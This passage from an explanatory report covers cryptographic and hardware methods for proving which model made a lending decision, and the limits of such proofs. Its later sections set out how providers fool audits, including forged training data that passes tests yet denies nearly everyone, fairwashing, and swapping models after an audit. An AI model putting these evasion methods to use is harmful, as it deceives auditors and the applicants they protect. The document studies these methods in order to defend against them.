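Such figures depend heavily on the method and the equipment. In *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), the smallest version of GPT-2 took 104 seconds for only 16 tokens, and the largest version tested took 526 seconds. *NanoZK* (2026) proves a model layer by layer, and each part of the proof is about 3.6 kilobytes, but some of its times for a model the size of GPT-2 are projections.

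Two systems from November 2026 handle much larger models. Solberg describes both, and the comparison of FlashProve with an ordinary run comes from Song.

| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 4 Maverick, with 401 billion weights, of which each token uses 16 billion | Qwen2.5-32B, with 32 billion weights |
| Length of text | 1,024 tokens | 4,096 tokens |
| Proving time on one graphics chip | About 9 seconds per text, in batches of 24 | 92.5 seconds |
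| Compared with an ordinary run | 71 to 93 times as long as reading the prompt | 41 to 50 times as long |
| Size of proof | 19 MB | 141 MB |
| What it proves | By default, one token | The whole reply |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |

Sable is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM per weight and token, but its proofs are not zero-knowledge. Solberg calculates that a secret model's weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs. A lender that used Sable to prove all its decisions would reach that number in 73 days, so Sable suits open models, or auditors who are allowed to see the weights.

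FlashProve would suit the applicant's case better. If the model's decision is the single word "refuse", proving one token is enough. Her file must fit into 1,024 tokens, and the model must always pick the most likely word, because FlashProve doesn't check random choices.

Both systems' proofs cover a whole-number version of the model, so, as with Lim and Yong's conversion of TinyLlama, the proof may cover a different model from the one that made the decision. Solberg's solution is to use the whole-number version for real decisions too. Its top-ranked next token matched the original's at 86.3% of positions, but on two other models the conversion changed scores on tests of knowledge and school mathematics by no more than 1.7 percentage points. A lender could test and approve the whole-number version as its official model, and how closely that version matched the original would then no longer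 matter.

### A credit-risk audit

Most lenders' scoring models are tiny by comparison. In *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues (2025) work through an audit in which a financial institution must show that its credit-risk scores come from the approved model. The institution is imaginary, but the researchers built and timed the software.

1. The institution converts its model into equations with ezkl, an open-source tool. It publishes a hash covering the equations, the weights and the lookup tables.
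2. A regulator approves a set of test inputs, whose Merkle root is public.
3. The institution proves that the committed model gives a particular score on an input from that set.
4. The auditor checks the proof and records the result as "compliant" or "non compliant". The auditor never sees the weights.

The test model was a neural network with about 7,800 weights and 24 inputs, trained on German credit records. On a desktop computer, a 21-kilobyte proof took 0.74 seconds to produce and 0.15 seconds to check. The model takes 6.7 millionths of a second to make a decision, so producing the proof took about 110,000 times as long. The lender could still prove all 100,000 of its decisions in about 21 hours.

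The researchers also proved runs of five image classifiers with up to 3.5 million weights. Each proof took between 7.7 and 7.9 seconds, although the largest classifier does 30 times as many multiplications as the smallest. They explain that ezkl pads its equations to a fixed size and chose the same size for all five. We can therefore learn little from these results about how proving time grows for bigger models.

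Fast proofs would also help with the what-if tests that Stewart proposes. If every answer came with a proof against the January commitment, the lender couldn't substitute a fairer version for the test. Proving all 50 answers would take 37 seconds.

The method converts the model to whole numbers, which can change its results by up to 0.1%, or 0.6 points on a score of 600. That is enough to reverse a decision close to the cut-off. The version of ezkl that Scaramuzza and colleagues used also needs a one-time setup with a secret number, and anyone who kept that number could forge proofs. Anyone with a large quantum computer could forge them too, but the researchers accept that risk for an audit whose evidence has to last only five to ten years.

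They also point out that an institution could prove scores with its approved model while using another one for customers. They suggest linking every real input and output to the model's commitment. The lender's March record links the applicant's input and score this way. If a different model gave her 571 and the approved model would have given her 640, the lender can't prove that the 571 in its log came from the approved model.

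### Proving that an explanation is genuine

A lender might make a decision with one model and calculate the explanation from a more innocent-looking one, or adjust the explanation method's settings until the result looked harmless. Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025) try to prevent both in *ExpProof*.

Their system proves LIME explanations, which are based on how the model treats people similar to the applicant. The bank commits to its model in advance and fixes the method's settings. When the applicant asks for an explanation, the process runs as follows:

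1. The bank has already committed to a random number, and the applicant now sends another. The sum of the two determines 300 invented people similar to her, so neither side can choose convenient ones.
2. The bank runs the committed model on all 300 and proves the results.
3. People more like the applicant count for more. Someone at distance d from her gets the weight exp(−d²/σ²), where σ is a fixed setting. The bank proves these weights with a lookup table.
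4. The bank fits a simple formula to the results, with one coefficient for each input. The five largest coefficients are the explanation.

Proving every step of the fitting would take too long, so the bank proves only that its formula is nearly the best possible. It supplies a lower bound, a number that no formula's error can fall below. If its formula has an error of 0.52 and the bound is 0.51, no other formula's error can be more than 0.01 lower.

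Yadav and colleagues tested neural networks with two layers of 16 units, and small groups of decision trees, on three public datasets, two of them about credit. For the networks, a proof took at most 1.5 minutes to produce and 0.12 seconds to check. The most practical version, which leaves out the weights in step 3, took 1.17 minutes and gave explanations of about the same quality. Converting the networks to four decimal places made them about one percentage point less accurate.

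If the applicant is far from the cut-off, the model may reject all 300 invented people, and the explanation will be empty. A second version of the method first looks for the nearest point at which the decision changes and explains the model there. This version took 4.85 minutes.

The proof stops the bank from tampering with the explanation, but the bank could still train its model so that biased decisions get innocent-looking explanations. Yadav and colleagues say that preventing this would require a proof of how the bank trained the model. Even without such manipulation, a LIME explanation is weak evidence that a particular refusal was wrong, as Freiesleben and colleagues showed. Proving what score the model gives a corrected file would be more useful.

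### Which decisions to prove

The lender can wait to prove a decision until somebody objects or an auditor selects the case, even months later, as long as it keeps the model, the inputs and the random numbers. It doesn't need to store the execution trace, because rerunning the whole-number model gives the same values every time.

The table shows how long the proofs would take on one machine if 4% of applicants objected, the rate Stewart gives for disputes over credit records.

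| | All 100,000 decisions | 4,000 disputed decisions | Random sample of 299 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score from a small network | 21 hours | 49 minutes | 4 minutes |
| LIME explanation | 81 days | 3 days | 6 hours |
| Language model reading 4,096 tokens | 107 days | 4 days | 8 hours |

The cost of a proof matters less when the decision is worth more. Solberg estimates that proving a request of 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents. At that price, a lender would pay $6,400 to prove all 100,000 of its decisions in a year, which is little compared with the value of the loans. A chat service with a billion such requests a day would pay $64 million a day, so it could afford to prove only a sample and the answers that customers dispute.

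### Trusting the hardware instead

A trusted execution environment can provide similar evidence with far less computation. The chip loads the lender's encrypted model and checks both the model and the applicant's inputs against the published commitments. It then runs the model and signs the score together with a hash of the program, so the applicant's expert only has to check the signature.

Scaramuzza and colleagues cite tests on image classifiers in which this took 1.05 to 2.13 times as long as an ordinary run. Some of the delay came from memory limits that newer chips have largely removed.

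According to Song, trusting the chip's maker means relying on its signing keys, its built-in software, and the chip's resistance to side-channel attacks, which reveal secrets through clues such as timing or power use. One successful attack can expose the model and let the attacker fake results. With a zero-knowledge proof, a spy who steals the model from the lender's computer still can't use it to prove a false score.

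Physical attacks are a particular problem in a dispute, because the lender may own the machine. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that NVIDIA's white paper on its H100 chip excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" from what the protection covers. The applicant would have better evidence if the chip were in a data centre the lender did not control.

Hardware has one advantage over a later proof. If the chip signed the score in March, the signature is evidence about the run that decided her case, whereas a proof produced in September shows only that the committed model gives the same score.

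### A committee that holds the key

The lender could also let a group of outsiders repeat the run. *Constrained Policy Optimization for Provably Fair Order Matching* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes this for a trading system in which a model matches buyers with sellers. The operator publishes a hash of its model and stores the weights in encrypted form, and a committee holds the decryption key. If somebody challenges a result, the committee repeats the run and signs a joint statement on whether the result matches. A program on a blockchain then decides the challenge.

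No member holds the whole key. In a simple version, the key is 7, and the operator hides it in the line y = 7 + 3x. One member gets the value at x = 1, which is 10, another gets the value at x = 2, which is 13, and a third gets the value at x = 3, which is 16. Any two of them can work out the line and find the key at x = 0, but one value alone is consistent with every possible key. A curve of higher degree requires more members to cooperate.

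For a loan dispute, the members might be a regulator, a consumer group, an audit firm, a university and a bankers' association. If any three of the five can use the key, three dishonest members could steal the model, and three absent ones could block a challenge. If four are needed, theft becomes harder, but any two members can block a challenge.

Whoever repeats the run needs the decrypted weights and could copy them. EigenAI reduces this risk by releasing the key only inside trusted hardware. Cheng and colleagues accept that everyone has to trust their committee. Their other option is to publish the weights so that anyone can repeat the run, but few lenders would agree to that.

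Another design splits the computation among several parties so that none of them sees all the data. According to *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026), much of the overhead comes from communication between the parties. Scaramuzza and colleagues cite one such system that took 22 seconds to generate a single token from a model with 7 billion weights. These designs also rely on the parties not colluding.

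### What a judge could rely on

| | Zero-knowledge proof | Trusted execution environment | Key-holding committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| What outsiders learn | The score | The score | The score, and the members who repeat the run may see the model and her file |
| Who or what must be trusted | The mathematics, the checking program and sometimes the setup | The chip's maker, and whoever has access to the machine | Enough of the members |
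| Cost | About 70 to 110,000 times the original run | Up to about twice the original run | One run for each member who repeats it, and the upkeep of the committee |
| Can a judge rely on it? | Yes, if an expert explains what it proves | Yes, if there is also evidence that nobody tampered with the machine | Yes, much as with testimony from independent experts |

A judge can't read a zero-knowledge proof and will only see a program's report that it is valid. But each side's expert can run a separate checking program on the same proof, and they should get the same answer. Checking takes a fraction of a second for a small scoring model. Solberg's proofs for the 32-billion-weight model, which are not zero-knowledge, take 19 seconds to check. The experts are then more likely to argue about whether the equations describe the lender's model, and whether the commitments are the ones the lender published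 in January and March. Computer-checked proofs can settle part of the argument. FlashProve's developers used the proof checker Lean to verify that their protocol is sound. They tested the programs that carry it out but did not prove them correct.

The applicant would probably find the committee easiest to understand, because she can read that a consumer group and a regulator ran the model and got the same refusal. To check the zero-knowledge proof, she would need a program from somebody she trusts, such as the same consumer group. Having her expert repeat the run is simpler than any of the three, if the lender allows it. The zero-knowledge proof is most useful when the lender will not give anyone access to its model, or when the result has to convince people who don't trust the expert.

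## What can a passed check fail to show?

Suppose the applicant's March refusal passes every technical test. The lender opens its commitments, an expert's re-run gives the recorded score of 571, and a zero-knowledge proof confirms it. These results show that the committed model gives 571 on the committed inputs, but the refusal may still be wrong.

A definition from Freiesleben and colleagues helps to locate the mistake. A lender would ideally lend to everyone who is going to repay, but it can't know who will. It therefore sets a threshold τ and aims to lend to people whose true probability of repaying is above τ. The lender doesn't know that probability either, so in practice it checks whether

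m(f) > τ,

where f is what the file says about the applicant and m(f) is the model's estimate from it. The technical checks confirm this calculation. They don't show that the file is true, that the estimate is good, or that the law allows the lender to decide this way.

### False data

The lender can prove a score just as easily from a file that contains a wrong debt figure or another woman's default as from a correct one. Signatures from outside sources help only a little. A credit bureau's signature would show that the lender did not invent an entry, but a bureau can sign a report that mixes up two people.

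The remedy is to correct the file against outside evidence, such as bank statements, and then run the committed March model again.

A lender can make a mistake about an applicant even when her file is accurate. Suppose the lender requires a 90% chance of repayment, and 85% of people with her income, debts and history repay. Refusing her follows the lender's policy, although she would most likely have repaid. Freiesleben and colleagues use the term "inductive risk" for the chance of such mistakes that a lender accepts. To challenge such a refusal, she needs facts the model did not use, or an argument that the threshold is too strict.

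### An unlawful rule, applied correctly

Suppose half of the 100,000 applicants are women, and the model approves 40,000 men and 30,000 women. The lender could attach a valid proof to every decision, and nobody who looked at a single proof would learn that the model approved more men than women.

*Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (Lafargue, Laurindo Monteiro and colleagues, 2025) defines the disparate impact ratio, a common measure of such differences, as the lower group approval rate divided by the higher one. Here it is 60% / 80% = 0.75, and regulators often want at least 0.8. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the US Supreme Court held that a hiring requirement can be unlawful because of its effects, even if the employer does not use race to decide. But the employer can defend a requirement that relates to the job, so a low ratio is a reason to investigate but does not prove a violation.

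The remedy is to test for discrimination across many people whom the lender did not choose. Lafargue and colleagues study a company that picks a sample to look both fair and representative. In an honest sample of 250 men and 250 women, the lender would have approved about 200 of the men and 150 of the women. By swapping 11 records, it could show 195 and 156 approvals, which makes the ratio of women's approvals to men's exactly 0.8. Each approval rate is then less than three percentage points from the true rate, a gap that chance alone could easily produce.

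They propose that a supervisor with access to all the data use statistical tests to compare the sample with the whole. These tests work better on large samples, where a difference is less likely to be due to chance. Drawing the sample at random from records the lender has already committed to prevents the lender from choosing it, provided the records are complete.

### A commitment to the wrong weights

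A commitment binds the lender to one model file, but the lender could have committed to a model that nobody approved. Anchuri and colleagues point out that any method for verifying a computation requires both sides to agree beforehand on what the provider is supposed to compute. If the lender's own commitment is the only description of the approved model, a proof shows that the lender used the same model throughout, but not that it was the model that had been approved.

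Confirming that a lender committed to the model a regulator tested requires a check against a register. The regulator could hash the exact file it tested and publish the hash with a version number and dates. The lender would then have to prove that its committed model is the registered one. Comparing the two published values wouldn't show this, because the lender's commitment includes a secret random number and so differs from the hash even when the file is the same. The lender could open the commitment to the regulator, or prove in zero knowledge that both values were made from the same file.

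The register also needs an entry for every converted copy of a model. A whole-number version made for proofs, or a compressed 8-bit version, has a different hash and sometimes gives different answers. For an open model, the customer can use a hash from the developer instead of one from a regulator.

### How a bad model gets certified

A register is useful only if its entry test is sound. Luck and colleagues examined nine schemes in which a provider proves to an auditor that a secret model is accurate, fair or protective of privacy. They found that six were at least partly vulnerable to a provider that forges its training data.

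- Three schemes certify accuracy: zkCNN, ezDPS, and a method by Zhang and colleagues for decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. None requires the provider to commit to its model before it sees the test data. All three mention public test data, which a provider could study first.
- Confidential-PROFITT certifies that a decision tree treats groups fairly, but it assumes that the provider commits to its real training data.
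- In *P2NIA* (2025), the provider supplies artificial data based on its own records, along with the model's answers. This protects people's privacy and gave more accurate fairness estimates than ordinary queries in tests. But the provider can change the answers, and even if it had to prove them, it would still know the audit data in advance.
- Confidential-DPproof certifies a training method that protects privacy, but does not check where the training data came from.

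The other three schemes are less vulnerable. In the one by Kang and colleagues, the provider commits to its model before the client reveals the test data. FairProof gives each customer a separate fairness certificate. OATH also checks the queries that real customers send, so it doesn't depend entirely on a test set that the provider might know.

The attack on accuracy leaves the training method alone and changes only the data. Luck and colleagues use an insurer that wants to deny claims:

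1. The insurer gets the audit cases and puts them in its training data with the correct answers.
2. For each case and each input, it adds two near-copies, one with the input slightly higher and one with it slightly lower. It labels all of them "deny". With 1,000 cases and 24 inputs, this adds 48,000 rows.
3. It trains a decision tree in the normal way, until every final branch contains only one kind of answer.

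The insurer's decision tree gives the right answer to every audit case, but Luck and colleagues prove that it denies every claim that is not almost identical to one of those cases. The insurer trained the tree correctly, so it can prove that as well.

A provider can attack a fairness audit by assigning random answers to the audit cases, so that men and women do equally well, and training the model to decide by sex in all other cases. The privacy attack needs no audit data. Private training adds enough random noise to hide any one record, so a provider can weaken a person's protection by including their record many times, without breaking any rule of the method.

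Luck and colleagues tested the accuracy and fairness attacks on public datasets, usually with 1,000 audit cases:

| Attack | Result on the audit data | Result on new data |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree trained to be wrong | Over 99% correct | Under 30% correct |
| Decision tree trained to deny | Denial rate close to an honest model's | Denies nearly everyone |
| Decision tree trained to decide by sex | Almost no gap between men and women | A gap of nearly 100 percentage points |
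| Neural network trained to be wrong | 88.8% correct | 69.8% correct |

The first result is the most dramatic but the least realistic, since few companies want a model that is wrong as often as possible. The insurer that denies nearly everyone, by contrast, has an obvious motive. The evidence on neural networks is preliminary, and the attack works clearly less well on them, partly because it is harder to control what they learn. The accuracy and fairness attacks also worked when the provider knew only part of the audit data.

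A provider can keep forged training data from looking odd to an auditor by adding extra copies of the audit cases until the averages match. Two standard tests, which compare the averages and the spread of each input, detected none of the forged datasets. The forged data resembled the audit data more closely than honest data did.

The proposed repair changes the order of events. The provider commits to its model, the auditor then draws fresh cases, and the provider proves how the committed model does on them. Let t be the highest acceptable error rate and δ a safety margin. The auditor accepts the model if its error rate on n fresh cases is at most t + δ. If the true error rate is above t + 2δ, the chance that the model passes anyway is at most

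2e^(−2nδ²).

With t = 5%, δ = 2 percentage points and 10,000 cases, the auditor accepts a model that makes errors on up to 7% of the sampled cases, and a model with a true error rate above 9% has less than a 0.1% chance of passing. The guarantee for fairness is looser. If the regulator allows a gap of 5 percentage points between men and women, the same δ rules out only gaps above 13 points, and the auditor needs 10,000 people in the smaller group for similar confidence.

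The auditor normally has to reveal the cases during the test, so it needs new ones for the next test. It could avoid this by using more cryptography to keep the cases hidden, or by checking real customers' queries continuously. Fresh cases are hard to find in lending, because nobody learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. The repair doesn't yet work for privacy, because the provider still chooses the training data. Luck and colleagues suggest that each person could sign their own record, which would expose copies, but they leave the details to future work.

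### Showing the auditor something better

Fairwashing means making a system look fairer to an auditor than it is. The term comes from a 2019 conference paper by Aïvodji and colleagues, *Fairwashing: the risk of rationalization*, which describes how a company can present a simple, fair-looking model as an explanation of its opaque model's decisions. Researchers now also use the term when a provider answers an auditor's queries with a better model than the one its customers get.

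*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) recounts a similar case outside research, reported by Reuters in 2025, involving Meta's Ad Library, a public search tool. Meta tracked the search terms that Japanese regulators used to look for scam ads, ran the same searches, and deleted the ads it found. The regulators then saw fewer scam ads without Meta having to check its advertisers systematically. *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm* (2026) models a related tactic, where a platform rewords or relabels harmful content to score better on a published measure.

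*Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) proves that an auditor who has only the provider's answers cannot detect fairwashing. The auditor needs something to compare those answers with.

*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) studies an auditor who has a set of cases with known correct answers. If the provider knows those cases, it can always find answers that look both fair and plausible. If the auditor keeps them secret, a provider that changes answers to look fair risks getting suspiciously many of them wrong. In the paper's tests, providers could still hide fairness gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points. Larger audits, of up to 5,000 cases, nearly eliminated this in only one of four settings, recognising whether a person in a photograph is smiling. That task is easy, so good models mostly agree and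 altered answers stand out. Loan repayment is much harder to predict, so secret test cases would probably help less in auditing a lender.

Godinot and colleagues instead hide which answers the auditor checks. In an ordinary audit of 200 men and 200 women, a provider can conceal one percentage point of unfairness by changing two answers. In their design, the provider must answer a longer list, say 2,000 cases, and commit to all the answers. The auditor then retrieves 400 of them with an encrypted request, which lets the provider's computer return the requested answers without revealing which ones the auditor chose. Each retrieval takes about a millisecond for a small database.

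The auditor also includes a few cases for which it already knows the provider's real answers. If the provider can't recognise these cases, they work like a random sample of its answers, so the more answers the provider changes, the more likely the auditor is to catch it.

Lowering the gap by one point over 2,000 cases takes ten changes, the same share as two in 400. The cheat has to make more changes than that because a random sample may show a larger gap than the whole list. Using three public datasets, Godinot and colleagues calculated that these extra changes often double the chance of detection. But they assumed enough changes to give the cheat at least an 80% chance of passing. Fewer changes might give the same chance and would be harder to detect. When one group made up only 8% of the list, the chance of detection stayed very small even with 50 known cases.

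Neither method stops a provider from changing its model after the audit. Verma, Padala and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how much unfairness it could then add while still giving the audited people the same answers. For two groups of equal size s, the gap can grow by

(N − B) / s,

where B is the number of people audited and N is the number whose answers the provider would want to change. Suppose a lender gets approval for a model that accepts 35,000 of 50,000 men and 35,000 of 50,000 women. It would like to accept the other 15,000 men and reject all 35,000 women, so N is 50,000. After an audit of 1,000 people, it could still create a gap of 98 percentage points, and after an audit of 20,000, a gap of 60.

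This is the worst case because it assumes a model that can memorise any set of answers. Ordinary models in the experiments could do less damage. A lender that had to prove each customer's result against the audited commitment could not make the switch.

### Changes after the model's answer

Suppose the model scores an applicant at 640, but the lender refuses her under a rule applied after scoring, which excludes anyone who has changed address twice in a year. Or suppose a loan officer reads her file and refuses her without giving a reason. A proof of the model's score would be valid in both cases, but it wouldn't show why she was refused.

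Garcia Bourrée and colleagues treat the model and the business rules around it as one system, which is also how an applicant experiences them. The lender should therefore commit to the later rules as well, and record the score and the final outcome. An auditor can then recompute each automatic step and compare the result with the lender's letter.

A person's judgement can't be recomputed, but it may still be sound. For example, the officer may know that the applicant has just lost her job. The remedy is review by a second person who took no part in the refusal, can see the recorded reasons, and has the power to reverse it.

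Someone should also look for patterns in how staff change the model's decisions. If the model approves 40,000 men and 30,000 women, and staff then refuse 500 of the men and 1,000 of the women, they overrule 1.25% of the men's approvals and 3.3% of the women's. Each refusal might look reasonable to a reviewer who sees only that file.

### What is left for a court to decide

The technical checks are still useful. Without them, a court might have to hear evidence about which model the lender ran in March, whether the software worked, and whether somebody edited the file in September. If the checks pass, the only question left about the applicant's debts is whether she owed $24,000 or $42,000, and a bank statement can settle that. This also helps in negotiations outside court, where Freiesleben and colleagues expect most disputes to end.

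The checks also make a discrimination claim easier to prove. An expert who finds that the committed model disadvantages women doesn't have to show separately that the lender used it on real customers. An honest lender can also use the checks to rebut a false accusation that it switched models.

A court or regulator may read too much into a valid proof. An expert who presents one should state exactly what it covers, for example "the registered model gives 571 on a file that lists debts of $42,000". The expert should also say who checked the debts, who tested the model for discrimination and on which cases, and whether anyone changed the result afterwards.
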